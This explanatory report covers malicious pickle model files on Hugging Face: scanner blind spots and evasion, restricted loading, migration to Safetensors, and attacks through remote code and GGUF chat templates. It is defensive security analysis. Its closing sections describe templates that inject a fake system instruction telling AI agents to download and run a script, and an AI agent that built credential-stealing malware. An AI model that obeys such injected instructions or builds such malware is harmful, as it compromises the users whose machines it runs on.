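In its April 2024 post about Wiz's research, Hugging Face said it could ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them while reducing the risk. It chose the third option "for now".

Hugging Face's main reason for continuing to support pickle was that people still used it a great deal. It argued that many of those uses were low-risk or only tests, so users preferred a familiar format to a safer one. It wanted to let them choose their own tools, and took on scanning uploads and labelling dangerous files. But at the request of Nicolas Patry, who created Safetensors, its post also urged users to start replacing their pickle files because the format "may be unsupported in the near future".

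Hugging Face also complained that large technology and security firms, and the open-source projects it relied on, had been "largely silent" and had left it to set the policy and pay for the protections. The complaint was partly fair, since only PyTorch's developers could change its unrestricted default. But in the same post, Hugging Face credited Microsoft with helping to build picklescan, the tool that checks Hugging Face's uploads.

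The post advised users to keep pickle out of production systems, yet Hugging Face's Inference API had been loading pickle files, including flagged ones. That is a good argument for banning pickle files, at least on the company's machines. There is also a case for banning them from the site, since a safer format already existed and most users cannot judge whether a warning matters.

A full ban would have affected many popular models. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face existed only as pickle files in March 2025. Their owners could also have moved them to GitHub or ModelScope, a Chinese model-hosting site. Neither had a scanner for malicious models when Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) uploaded test files there for *ShadowPickle*. So the choice depends largely on how well the middle way protects people.

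### Scanning

Picklescan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. It collects the names of the functions the file would import and compares them with lists of dangerous and harmless ones. According to Liu and colleagues, Hugging Face's version shows users any name on neither list and leaves the decision to them.

Lists of dangerous functions stay incomplete because a harmless-looking function can call a dangerous one internally. Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in libraries and three common add-on libraries, and found 133 functions that an attacker could use. The best of four scanners missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

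Adding more names doesn't solve this, because harmless models use some of the same functions. Attackers use `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but so do many models from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition software. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in a large sample of recent, popular repositories (the project pages that hold a model's files), and found that all were harmless. Hugging Face had labelled another 2,998 of the 8,859 scanned files "caution". If a third of pickle files carry a warning, people will probably learn to ignore it.

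A scanner also has to find and read the pickle instructions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were broken. Picklescan couldn't scan broken files properly, but a harmful call near the start of one can still run before loading fails. According to *Malicious ML Models on Hugging Face Exploit Broken Pickle Format* (Panchariya, 2025), the models contained code that opened a reverse shell, but they looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack.

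Liu and colleagues found that this was part of a wider problem. They identified 22 ways that five AI libraries can end up loading a pickle file, for example from inside an unusual kind of archive. All four scanners missed 19 of them. Seven of nine techniques for making a scanner stop with an error worked against all four. The security company Protect AI acknowledged some of the findings and updated its online scanner, but more than 40 other reports were still awaiting review when the paper appeared.

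In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan and colleagues ran five open-source tools on 3,000 malicious models, and 48.5% of the checks missed the attack. That average looks just as bad, but it means little because the tools differed so much. Picklescan and another scanner, ModelScan, missed all 3,000. Fickling caught every one but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, which makes it nearly useless as a warning.

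The paper's headline figure, a 63% evasion rate, applies to only one of its three attacks. That attack works only if the victim first installs a tampered Python package, and anyone who has done so may be compromised whatever model they load. The other two also require the victim to add a package or file. The researchers' test of 57 malicious models based on Liu and colleagues' functions gave a more worrying result. Picklescan flagged only seven, almost a year after Liu and colleagues had published.

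Hugging Face responded to the limits of scanning by adding more scanners. By April 2025 Protect AI had checked 4.47 million model versions on the platform, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, announced that its results would also appear on Hugging Face's file pages. These results should help against malware that antivirus companies already know.

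Scanning may help less against new pickle attacks. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded samples of their three attacks to Hugging Face, the platform's own pickle scanner marked two as suspicious because it did not recognise some names. The four other scanners, including those from VirusTotal and Protect AI, flagged nothing. The researchers uploaded only a handful of files, so this is weak evidence about the scanners in general.

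Qin and colleagues' own tool, DITTO, is meant to identify what a function is being used for. It simulates the file's instructions and gives the suspicious parts to a language model, which assesses whether they make sense as a way of rebuilding a model. In the researchers' test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, but the malicious models represented attacks the researchers already knew about. Attackers could also try to write files that mislead the language model.

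### Restricted loading

A restricted loader has an allowlist of permitted functions and stops if a file refers to anything else, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. PyTorch's version, called weights-only loading, permits a small set of functions for rebuilding tensors and other common parts of a model. It had been available since 2022, but users had to turn it on. By early 2025, PyTorch 2.6 had made it the default, the kind of change Hugging Face had wanted from other projects.

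In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even with weights-only loading turned on (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw, so the people at risk were those using older versions, including careful users who had turned the protection on themselves. The flaw was a software bug and does not show that allowlists are a bad idea.

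Compatibility has been a more lasting problem. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that weights-only loading would refuse. People had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries, including Nvidia's NeMo and the text-analysis library Flair, avoid the refusals by turning the protection off. When Liu and colleagues reported a way to attack NeMo through PyTorch files, Nvidia agreed that the problem was real but said it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable" and planned to look again in a year. Users of these libraries may not realise that PyTorch's safer default no longer applies.

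PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, creates a separate allowlist for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to identify which kinds of object the library's models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When someone loads a model, PickleBall permits only those functions. If the file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops only if something tries to use it. This allows it to load models that contain unneeded leftover details, such as training records.

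The researchers tested it on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing:

| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer, which loads a model and watches what it does | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious models in this study but none of the 3,000 in *ShadowPickle*. ModelTracer did better in *ShadowPickle*, where it missed only about a tenth of the malicious models, compared with almost half in this study. A scanner's detection rate evidently depends heavily on which attacks the researchers choose, so these rates are not reliable estimates of the chance of catching the next malicious upload.

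Weights-only loading, PyTorch's default, refused 95 harmless models, all from four popular libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. It loaded every model from the other 12 libraries, so the default was already enough for most of the libraries in this test. PickleBall loaded nearly half of the 95, but 44 of the 51 models it refused were YOLO models.

Someone also has to tell PickleBall which library and type of model to expect, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before it could analyse them. An attacker might find a way to combine permitted functions into something harmful, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

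### Replacing pickle

Kellas and colleagues also found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

The figure of 2.1 billion monthly downloads exaggerates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of them were from repositories that offered both pickle and Safetensors, and many of those users may have loaded the Safetensors copy. But repositories with only pickle accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

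Newer models use pickle much less. Qin and colleagues found pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 44.9%, because that study included old models that people still download. But it is good evidence that most people who publish popular new models no longer need pickle. Some of the remaining repositories used formats other than Safetensors. Many leading language models now come in Safetensors by default, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes, although people who adapt them sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings.

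Hugging Face's policy seems to have changed little. In 2026 the platform still hosted pickle files, labelled by its scanner, more than two years after the company warned that support might end soon. The case for a ban has become stronger since that warning, especially for new uploads. A ban on new uploads would affect roughly one in eleven popular new repositories and no existing models.

Old models are harder to replace because converting a pickle file normally requires loading it. HiddenLayer exploited this weakness in Hugging Face's conversion bot. A converter can use weights-only loading, or run on an isolated machine that holds no valuable credentials. But some of the models that weights-only loading refuses contain more than tensors, and Safetensors cannot store the other contents. Developers would have to move the other contents into a separate program, which users would then have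 to trust. Even after conversion, owners often keep the pickle file for people with older software.

### Attacks that don't need pickle

Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, runs Python files from a model's repository only if the user agrees through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Agreeing gives the repository's author the same power as a malicious pickle file would, whatever format the weights are in.

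On 24 November 2026 JFrog found a fake language model whose Python files stole passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had built the model and then run it on its own machine, which exposed the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account published another malicious model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

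In July 2026 researchers disclosed three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that a malicious repository could use them to bypass the consent step and run code on any machine that loaded it.

In September, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) described a less serious flaw in Transformers. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user refused, the library did not run the file but left it on the disk, where another program might later load it by mistake. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, knew of no fix when it published.

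These were ordinary bugs that developers can repair, but getting people to use the consent setting properly may be harder. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that few people have adopted either it or weights-only loading, because of compatibility concerns.

GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, stores data without pickle instructions, as Safetensors does. But a GGUF file usually also contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Older versions of one loading library ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could execute code on the user's machine. According to JFrog, the developers have since fixed that flaw. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* showed in 2025 that even a restricted template can add hidden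 instructions to the conversation.

On 26 November 2026 a researcher found this method in real use. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models from two accounts. Two of them contained a Windows program, hidden after the model's weights, that could spy on and control a computer. Software that runs GGUF files ignores anything after the weights, so the models worked normally. Days after uploading them, the attacker changed their templates so that each answer began with a command that, if the user ran it, extracted and started the hidden program.

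The three other models targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack would succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

The title's "2400+ victims" is wrong, as the article partly acknowledges. There were 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but one person can download a file several times. Loading the models did no harm by itself, and some people downloaded the first two before the attacker had changed the templates. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, but Ollama, another source of models, still had a copy of one available that day.

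Safetensors would have stopped only part of this. Its loader rejects a file with extra data after the weights, so an attacker couldn't have hidden the Windows program there. But Safetensors models have chat templates too, usually in a separate file, and a malicious template could add the same instructions.

Düzgün's scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF models (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). It read 572,184 chat templates without running them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). The detection tool Düzgün released looks for malicious templates and for data hidden in GGUF files. It does not check pickle instructions or a repository's Python code, so five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories is not the share of malicious models on Hugging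 Face. The scan would probably not have counted the 13 repositories that JFrog had reported two days earlier, even if they had still been online.
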